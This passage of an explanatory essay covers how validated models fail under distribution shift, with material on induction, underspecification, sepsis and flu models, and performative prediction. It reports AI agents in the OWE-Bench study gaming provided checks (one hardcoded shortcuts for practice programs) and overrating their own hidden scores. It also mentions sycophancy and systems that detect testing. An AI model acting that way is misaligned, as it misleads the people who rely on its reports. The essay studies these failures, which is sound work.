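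Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated data sets for Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. Inside the boundary, the true error was on average close to the cross-validation error, and outside it was much larger. In the example they describe in detail, the values ranged from 0 to 1, and the model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on 50 sites. Its cross-validation error was 0.08, and its true error was 0.07 inside the boundary and 0.44 outside. Dissimilarity was highest in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway. The dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true errors, while disagreement among the trees, which people often treat as a warning, did not match them.

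The method was less good at predicting how error varied within the boundary. When Meyer and Pebesma used the index to forecast the error at each place, the forecasts explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true errors. One weakness is that the index uses only the nearest training site, so a single odd site can make a whole region appear similar to the training data. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, instead count all the training sites within the threshold. In two simulations, their count predicted the errors better than the index did, with an R² of 0.74 against 0.57 for randomly placed sites and 0.71 against 0.40 for clustered ones. On a real map of plant diversity in South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training sites.

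The area of applicability also depends on how much error users will accept. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 sites in 50 tight clusters. Cross-validation gave an error of 0.019 on randomly chosen sites and 0.036 on whole clusters. The first error was lower because each test site had close neighbours in the training data. The lower error applied only to a small part of Europe, and the higher one applied to a much larger part.

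The area of applicability has two advantages over Pizzochero and Ratti's score. Its cut-off is tied to a measured error, and it works for models without an internal representation. But it needs inputs that are each meaningful on their own, such as rainfall or temperature. The brightness of a single pixel is not meaningful by itself, so a distance between internal representations makes more sense for images.

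### Familiar inputs with different outcomes

All these measures compare only inputs, so they miss cases where the inputs are familiar but their relation to the outcome has changed. If length is the only input, a one-metre pendulum on the Moon is at distance zero from one on Earth, but it swings much more slowly. An asthma patient whom a hospital sends home because of a low predicted risk can have the same record as a training patient who went to intensive care.

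In the example with three types, a perfect distance measure would reject every type C case, but the error on the remaining cases would still be 25%, compared with 14% in training. The larger share of type B alone would raise the error to 20%, which developers could foresee by counting cases of each type. The other 5 points arise because the model is now wrong on 40% of type B cases instead of 30%, and developers could not detect this from the inputs. Most of the drop in Maryland had this second cause, since 6.3 of the 8.4 points came from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes on inputs that both states share.

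Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that using a model in a new place assumes the learned relationships still hold there. Their simulations could not test this assumption, because the outcome was the same function of climate across Europe. The simulated outcome was also easy to predict from the inputs. In an earlier version of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) warn that distance will be less closely related to error when the inputs predict the outcome poorly, because unfamiliar conditions are then not the main source of error.

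Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) note in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* that a map model can rely on shortcuts, features that have no real connection with the outcome. An index that weights features by their importance to the model then gives these shortcuts a large weight. If a pneumonia detector relied on the metal token, a film with a familiar token would count as familiar whatever the lungs looked like. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that their count inherits spurious inputs from the model, and they recommend testing on separate regions to help expose them.

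Distance from past cases can also give false alarms. Feng and colleagues point out that a large shift in an input does little harm if the model hardly uses it. Even for an important input, the pattern may still hold beyond the training cases. For example, someone who has timed pendulums up to one metre long could safely apply the rule they found to a two-metre one.

Developers can reduce the distance without making the model more accurate. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One had ordinary training, and the other used DANN, which also trains the network to represent old and new images so similarly that a classifier cannot tell them apart. Measured on these representations, the mix and new-case terms together fell from 7.4 points with ordinary training to 1.7 with DANN.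 But the relation term rose from about zero to 5.3 points, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images.

For example, suppose the new images contain a larger share of farmland. The network can make the two sets look identical only by giving some farmland the same representation as another kind of land, and the last layer then cannot tell them apart.

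## What a passed validation test proves

Most developers rely more on a single number, the model's accuracy on held-out cases, than on distances. A mathematical guarantee supports that number, but only under strict conditions.

### The guarantee

Suppose a model is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test cases. Each case is an independent draw from the source P, and the developers finished the model before they looked at any of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the measured error is likely to be from the true error:

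P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of test cases. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 cases. With 95% confidence, the measured error is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, which puts the model's true accuracy between 93.6% and 96.4%. "95% confidence" means that at least 95% of all such test sets would give a measured error this close to the true one.

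Hoeffding's inequality holds for any source and any model, including a network that nobody understands. Its margin can be wider than necessary. For 9,500 right answers out of 10,000, a calculation specific to that result gives a margin of about 0.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so results for rare conditions are much less certain. The NIH test of Chapagai and colleagues included 276 images with pneumonia. Even if every image came from a different patient, the inequality gives a margin of about 8 points for the share of those cases that the network detects.

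### Cases the test did not include

Suppose 20% of the later cases are of a type absent from the test, and the model is right on half of them. It is still right on 95% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. The test correctly measured the model's accuracy on P, which is still about 95%, but people are now using the model on a different source.

If developers know what share of later cases will be new, they can use the test result to set limits on the model's later accuracy. With 20% new cases, accuracy must lie between 76%, if the model gets all the new cases wrong, and 96%, if it gets them all right. This range assumes that familiar inputs still go with the same outcomes. If that relation has changed too, the test result provides no lower limit.

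An average score can also hide failures on cases that the test did include. A model with 95% accuracy could be wrong on every case of a type that makes up 5% of the test.

### Hume's argument

The past success of models that passed validation tests does not by itself show that the next model to pass will work well. The Scottish philosopher David Hume published the classic objection to this kind of inference in 1739. In one of his examples, people expect a loaf of bread to nourish them because bread that looked like it always has. The inference needs a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on induction reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma about how anyone could support that premise.

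Hume held that pure reasoning, as in mathematics, can't prove that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Such reasoning establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's bread will be poisonous. Experience can't prove the premise either. The premise has served people well so far, but concluding that it will keep doing so requires inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones, which assumes the premise is true.

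The dilemma also applies to Hoeffding's inequality. Mathematicians can prove the inequality because it assumes that all the cases come from one source, but nobody can prove that next year's patients will come from the same source as last year's.

In 1947 the philosopher Donald Williams tried to answer Hume with mathematics of this kind. Most large samples closely match the population they come from, so Williams concluded that any given sample very probably does. Ian Hacking later objected that "probably" changes its meaning between the premise and the conclusion. A method can be right for most samples without its result being credible for each one. For example, an unlucky run of tosses of a fair coin can give a 95% interval for the rate of heads that lies entirely above one half. Someone who knows the coin is fair should not be 95% sure that this interval contains the true rate.

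Some philosophers defend using past experience to justify induction, even though the argument is circular. They point out that it uses induction as a rule of inference and does not list the reliability of induction among its premises. But a foolish rule can support itself in the same way. Someone who always expects the opposite of what has usually happened will mostly have been wrong, and by that rule should now expect to be right. David Papineau concedes that the argument cannot persuade a sceptic and is "not supposed to do very much". It lets people who already trust induction check that their beliefs are consistent.

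Others, including Samir Okasha and John Norton, deny that all inductive inferences share one premise. The future resembles the past only in some respects. For example, a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to stay under 40 forever. On this view, each inference rests on its own factual assumption, which people support with other evidence, and that evidence rests on further assumptions. The justification is then no longer circular, as Hume argued it was, but it has no obvious end. This reply is more useful to anyone who has to decide about a model, because they can check a specific assumption such as "the hospital will keep the same scanners" but can't check that "the future will resemble the past".

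Hume attributed such inferences to habit, an instinct that may serve people better than reasoning would, and did not recommend that they stop making them. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant that the inferences are unjustified or only that reasoning does not produce them.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The counting argument about bowls of oatmeal is the core of the no-free-lunch theorems, which resemble part of Hume's argument. If every possible way of assigning yes-or-no outcomes to inputs has equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on inputs it has not seen.

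A held-out test doesn't change this average. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, each with one of two outcomes, and developers use 600 for training and 200 for testing. Their model is right on 190 of the 200 test inputs. The remaining 200 inputs can still have any of 2²⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes. Averaged over all these combinations, the model is right on half of the remaining inputs, and so is any model that failed the test.

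This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality. Giving every assignment the same weight means treating the outcomes as 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Anyone who believed this would have to regard 190 right answers out of 200 as a coincidence with a probability of less than 1 in 10⁴³. Hoeffding's inequality implies that such misleading scores are extremely rare, but what a person should believe after seeing a high score depends on what they believed before.

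Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the theorems as versions of the first half of Hume's dilemma. The theorems limit what anyone can prove mathematically about algorithms that use only data, and they do not address the appeal to experience.

The comparison with Hume is weaker than it looks, because Hume claimed only that nobody can prove that past patterns will continue, whereas under the theorems' average, past patterns are no guide at all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that such pessimism about learning contradicts experience. This objection answers the theorems but not Hume, because it relies on learning having worked in the past.

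In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti distinguishes two things that supervised learning needs: the assumption that the world will not change drastically, and an inductive bias. The assumption alone leaves too much open, since tomorrow's world could still have blue skies but have apples without seeds. A validation test helps developers choose between inductive biases, but only on the assumption that the world stays much the same.

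### Two inferences from one test

Spelda and Stritecky's *Human Induction in Machine Learning* describes two inferences involved in using a tested model. The model generalises from its training cases to new ones, and people infer that the place where they will use it is sufficiently like the test set. When a hospital adopts a model, the measured accuracy carries over only if the second inference is correct.

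The two inferences can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A test on 10,000 X-rays from one hospital provides 10,000 cases for judging the model but only one hospital for judging whether it will work at others. Suppose developers have moved similar models to ten new hospitals and nine of the models kept their accuracy. Laplace's formula, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), then gives a probability of 10/12, or 83%, that the model will keep its accuracy at the next hospital. The formula assumes that the order of the hospitals makes no difference, so the next one could just as well have been among the first ten. This assumption is another version of the premise that Hume questioned, and Spelda and Stritecky conclude that statistics cannot justify the human inference without circular reasoning.

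They consider the inference from a passed test least secure where outcomes are unstable or nobody can check them. For example, astronomers use learned models to reconstruct images of distant objects from sparse radio signals, and geologists use them to reconstruct ancient climates. Attackers who alter a model's inputs create a similar problem, because they look for the cases in which the test was misleading.

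Spelda and Stritecky propose justifying the choice of a method on the grounds that it is the best available, not that it is reliable. They borrow a procedure from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that averages the predictions of competing methods, giving more weight to those with better records. After n rounds with m methods, the procedure's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 1.78√(ln m / n) below that of the best method. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the difference is at most 0.027, however the outcomes arise. But the best method may be poor, and if it scores 0.55, the procedure is guaranteed only about 0.52. The procedure also requires the outcome after each round. Where nobody can observe the outcomes, Spelda and Stritecky accept that a method is at most the best one relative to what people can observe now.

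### Models that tie on the test

A validation score also does not show which pattern a model has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines underspecification, in which one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere.

In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2, a two-day infection with β = 0.7 and a 20-day infection with β = 0.25 fit the counts equally well. In this model, the two-day infection peaks with 4.5% of the population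 infected at once, and the 20-day infection with 48%. Held-out counts from the same early weeks could not distinguish between these forecasts.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on the photographs in ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They then tested the copies on altered images and on ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

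| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images hardly predicted its score on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, the scores varied only about twice as much as on ordinary images, so the effect depends a good deal on what changes. Even so, two copies disagreed on an average of 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16% of those in ImageNet.

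The same problem occurs in much simpler models. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, and neighbouring variants are often near-duplicates. The researchers built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure, each using a different choice among the near-duplicates. All 1,000 did about equally well on new British participants in a large health study. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, and a score's rank in one group was only weakly related to its rank in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

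In one study, 100 versions of the language model BERT scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Despite their similar scores, the versions relied on a gender shortcut to very different degrees. The correlation between their choices and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues failed for another reason. Using the hospital as a cue lowered their loss, so the networks that relied on it most would have scored best on a validation test with films from the same hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified case, models that use the shortcut and models that use the intended pattern score equally well in validation, and a good model may already be among the candidates. Developers can look for it with additional tests without giving up accuracy on the original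 one. They have to change the data or the training objective to repair a structural failure.

Underspecification also occurs in recent speech models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, six times using 460 hours of audiobook recordings, each time with a different random seed. The share of words that the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

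All six versions began from the same weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the examples and which parts of the network were randomly disabled during training. Most of the variation that the team examined remained when they trained without disabling any parts, which suggests that the order was the main cause. A larger model (8 billion parameters) showed the same contrast over three seeds, with a spread of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

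The team also compared this variation with the error bars that researchers usually report. For Black speakers in another collection, whose speech the models transcribed worst, the usual 95% interval was 1.76 points wide, while the results of the six versions spanned 4.68 points. The interval reflects only which recordings were in the test, so a bigger test set would narrow it without reducing the differences between training runs. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the differences between seeds but did not remove them, and training for three passes instead of one did not reduce them.

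Seeds do not always matter this much. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained 50 language models from scratch in several sizes, with different seeds for each size. Accuracy on four standard tasks was generally consistent between seeds. Only two models were clear outliers, and sudden jumps in their loss had already shown that they were unusual. This suggests that the choice of seed usually has little effect on ordinary accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour under a shift, since D'Amour and colleagues also found consistent accuracy until they changed the images.

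### Using one test set many times

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if developers finish a model before they see its test results. If they test many finished models on the same cases, the margin of error grows slowly with the number of models. For a million models and 10,000 cases, all the measured errors are within 3.0 percentage points of the true ones with 95% confidence. But researchers who use a popular test set usually adjust their next model based on the last one's score. This can inflate scores further, much as picking the best of 100 useless rules does.

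By 2019, researchers had been doing this for almost a decade with ImageNet and with CIFAR-10, a set of very small images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the same instructions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

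| Model | Original ImageNet accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain the drop, because the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most 1 point. That leaves overfitting to the old test images, or a shift between the old images and the new ones. Recht and colleagues could not separate these for any single model, so they compared many. If overfitting were the main cause, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy, because researchers had developed them with a longer record of scores on the old images. Instead, the newer models lost slightly less than the older ones. On average, each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1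 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 it corresponded to 1.7.

The team also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest of their new photographs. Both findings suggest that most of the drop came from slightly harder images, and that years of reusing the test set had done less damage than many people feared. But a careful attempt to reproduce the source of the images still changed accuracy by more than ten times the margin of random error. An ImageNet score is therefore precise only for images from the original source, which nobody managed to recreate.

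The stable ranking is compatible with the results on random seeds, because a validation test can show which of two clearly different models is better and still be useless for choosing between two that tie. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues compared had original accuracies from 21% to 83%, and the shift was mild. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose accuracies differed by a few tenths of a point.

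### Development cases and hidden cases

Current AI agents face a similar problem when they test their own work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database and designing an electric aircraft, with eight attempts at each. For most tasks, an agent could test its design on provided cases, and the researchers then scored it on hidden ones. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best achievable result.

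On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both sets of cases the same way, designs scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the other set. The difference depended on how the two sets were related.

| Provided cases | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 10.6 |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 23.8 |

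The agents used the provided cases to develop their designs, so these are not strictly validation cases, and a gap could come from overfitting. Cole and colleagues warn that a raw gap is not by itself evidence of this, because the hidden cases may be harder, may deliberately differ from the provided ones, or may have noisy scores. In one task, the agents had to design a way to detect faulty bearings from their vibrations. Every design had a perfect score on the provided data, and the average gap was 67 points. But the hidden cases came from machines the agents had never seen, so a large drop was to be expected even without overfitting.

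To separate the causes, the researchers compared the agents' designs with a fixed reference where they had one. For concrete buildings, this was the best-known designs, which they scored on both sets. The gap between the two sets was 0.107 larger for the agents' designs than for the best-known ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set, so overfitting can account for less of the gap than the raw scores suggest.

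In other tasks, the cause is visible in the agents' own work. In one, they had to speed up MicroPython, a program that runs code on small devices. GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the interpreter, and it measured speed only on those programs. The average gap on this task was 25 points, even though the hidden programs were of the same kind as the practice ones. Across the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

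As with ImageNet, the ranking of models stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between scores on the provided and hidden cases. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which came fifth on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones. In a task that involved reconstructing machine parts from drawings, its best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on hidden parts of the same kinds.

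The agents did not foresee these losses. When the researchers asked each model to predict its hidden scores from a log of its work, the predictions averaged 21 points too high. On two tasks, the researchers gave agents another hour and told some of them to test every change on the provided cases. The agents given this instruction left their designs unchanged more often, but scored no better on the hidden cases than the others. Cole and colleagues also examined failed attempts on the seven tasks where the provided scores predicted the hidden scores least well. On five of those tasks, the main failure was that the agent had never tested its design on cases like the hidden ones.

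## What changes between the test and later use

The engineering agents were tested on hidden cases as soon as they had finished, but hospitals and banks use a model for years after its test, often in places where nobody has measured its performance. Their decisions can also change the outcomes the model predicts. Some recent AI systems can detect that they are being tested.

### A different hospital

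Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-record software covers about half of US patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a form of logistic regression, to warn of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often it is right, so Tech Brew (2021) misdescribed the model as correct 63% of the time. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to a news report in the AI Incident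 Database. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic's reply answers the complaint about false alarms, but not the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold also could only have lowered the share of sepsis patients the program caught, which was already just one third.

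A better defence of Epic's figures comes from one of the Michigan researchers, who says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two groups defined sepsis and its onset differently, and Epic relied on billing codes. The drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what counts as a correct prediction. If the same record gets one label from a billing code and another from a clinical definition, that is a relation shift, even if the patients are identical.

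The billing codes also affected what the program learned. Tech Brew reports that Epic trained it to flag when doctors would bill for sepsis treatment, and quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 researchers: "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing." Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. This is the same kind of leak as predicting high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it. The explanation fits a later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), in which the program could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

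For a program meant to give early warning, a pattern that depends on the doctor's suspicion is incorrect at every hospital, including those where Epic developed it. But the program's accuracy also varied in external tests, with AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This could mean that it had also learned true signs of sepsis that are less reliable in complicated cases, which would be overextension. The published evidence does not show how much of the failure came from the incorrect pattern and how much from overextension.

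Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees. It is trained locally, using a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

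| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to raise an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also seems to depend much less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

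The thresholds still don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, much as the X-ray network's edema threshold failed at Stanford. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the program gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one.

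### The same place, later

Google Flu Trends is the best-known model to fail over time. Starting in 2008, it used search queries to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its figures with a lag of a week or two, so a good estimate from searches would have been valuable.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google's program for estimating doctor visits for flu-like illness went wrong. Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from only a few flu seasons. Any search that becomes more common every winter fits such data well, so the engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. In 2009 a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season, and the program missed it. Google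 revised the program, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 it estimated about twice as many visits as the CDC. A projection from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate.

The failure of 2009 looks like overextension. Winter searches really were correlated with flu in ordinary years, but the program also relied on them in 2009, when flu came in spring. The later errors are harder to classify. Lazer and colleagues suspect changes to Google's own search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches. People would then have searched for flu terms more often even if no more of them were ill. This would be a relation shift, because the same number of searches would correspond to fewer patients. News coverage of the flu could have had a similar effect. But Google never published the full list of terms, so outsiders could not tell which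 relations had failed, or whether some had fitted the early data only by luck.

Gradual decay is common in less famous models. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from areas such as health care, finance, transport and weather. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, so a steady record is weak evidence that a model will remain accurate.

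A count like this doesn't show why accuracy fell, because the later cases may be harder. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time in 2023 and is right 84% of the time in 2026, and a new model trained on recent cases reaches 85% on the same 2026 test. Then the age of the old model explains one point of the drop, and the other five come from harder cases. The sepsis study made this kind of comparison by running both versions on the same patients, although the versions also differed in design.

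When outcomes are available for some later cases, developers can learn more by using the three-term split of Cai and colleagues. For their satellite network, almost none of the performance loss over time fell in the relation term. This rules out a change in what the familiar images showed, but the network may still have relied on a shortcut that worked only on the older images, so the kind of failure remains undecided. Reweighting the old cases would not have helped Google Flu Trends if the searches had come to mean something different.

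### A policy based on the pattern

People can also change a relation by acting on it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas criticised economists' use of estimates of how people had behaved under past policies to predict the effects of new ones. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relation the prediction relies on.

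One of Lucas's examples was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose the true relation, in percent, is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation varies around 2% for years, everyone expects 2%, and unemployment averages 5%. An economist who plots the data will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment, and more years of data under the same policy will confirm it. The government then raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there, hoping to lower unemployment to 3%. This works until people come to expect 6% inflation, when unemployment returns to 5%. The economist's line is now wrong by two points, although the true equation, which relates unemployment to the difference between actual and expected inflation, hasn't changed.

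This is an overextended pattern. Expected inflation stayed the same throughout the original data, like gravity in the pendulum timings, so the economist could not estimate its effect. In the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment, as this argument would suggest, although rising oil prices were also a cause. Lucas proposed modeling how people form expectations and make choices, and deriving the effects of a policy from that.

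### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. People can also respond to a model by trying to get a better score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions customers who change their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works.

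Let θ be the model's parameters, and D(θ) the source of cases that results when people act on that model's predictions. A model can then be best in two ways.

- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ_S), the cases that arise while θ_S is in use.
- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if its average loss on D(θ_O) is at least as low as the loss any other model θ would have on its own cases, D(θ).

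Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest cases eventually makes it stable if the loss has a suitable shape and the source of those cases responds only weakly to changes in the model. If these conditions fail, the model can keep changing indefinitely.

They illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends on the prediction. In a version with specific numbers, one type of coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ. A second type follows the same formulas for tails. When no model is in use, θ is 0 and the first type lands heads 70% of the time. A model trained on those tosses predicts 70%, which raises the true rate to 74%. A retrained model predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the true rate meet at 75%, where the model is stable.

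The stable model is not optimal. Its average squared error is 0.1875, whereas a model that predicts 83.3% has an average of 0.1833, the lowest possible. The coins then land heads 76.7% of the time, so the prediction is almost seven points too high, but it makes the coins more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

If the coins are loans and heads means default, a bank with the stable model will find at every audit that its forecasts are right. But five of the 75 percentage points exist only because the bank acts on the forecast. The audit cannot reveal this because every borrower in it paid the higher rate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability similarly: the data a stable model brings about cannot refute the claim that the model is the best one.

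The 75% forecast is accurate for borrowers under the bank's current policy, but using it as their risk at an ordinary interest rate applies it too broadly. The asthma rule of Caruana and colleagues was likewise accurate only under the care patients were then receiving, but its failure would have been visible as extra deaths.

The same effect may have mildly influenced the test of the revised sepsis program. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the program's measured accuracy. A large effect seems unlikely, because they found no noticeable change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and all four systems had already been using alerts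 from the old one. Nobody could check this by running both versions silently, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

The bank at least has data about the interest rates it charges. A learner that never tries an alternative can stay wrong about that alternative indefinitely while correctly predicting everything it observes.

The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo analysed this situation in a 2016 paper that introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium. In their setup, none of the agent's possible models of the world is the true one. The agent's action determines what data it sees, and it adopts the model that best fits those data. If the original action is the best one under that model, the agent has no reason to change and is in equilibrium. The best-fitting model is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from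 the true probabilities, which is also the one with the lowest average cross-entropy loss.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are mistaken. In their simplest case, the model can either agree with the user or correct the error, and the user then approves or disapproves. The model's possible beliefs have a single parameter, b, which is the probability that users approve of agreement. The probability that they approve of correction is set to 1 − b, so the model cannot represent users who like both.

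Suppose users really approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections. If the agent always agrees, it sees 60% approval, and the belief that fits best is b = 0.6. This belief predicts its experience perfectly. It also implies that corrections would win only 40% approval, so the agent goes on agreeing. If the agent had always corrected people, the best fit would have been b = 0.2, and it would have gone on correcting them. In general, an agent that agrees a share s of the time, when the true approval rates are p_A for agreement and p_C for correction, arrives at

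b = s·p_A + (1 − s)(1 − p_C).

With these numbers, b is above one half whenever the agent agrees more than 75% of the time. The table compares this agent with one that knows both approval rates.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Agent that knows both rates | Agent with one parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 80% | Corrects | Keeps doing whichever it started with |
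| 30% | 40% | Corrects | Switches back and forth |
| 80% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |

An agent that knows how often users approve of corrections and of agreement will become honest if users approve of corrections more often. An agent that doesn't know both rates is certain to become honest only if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

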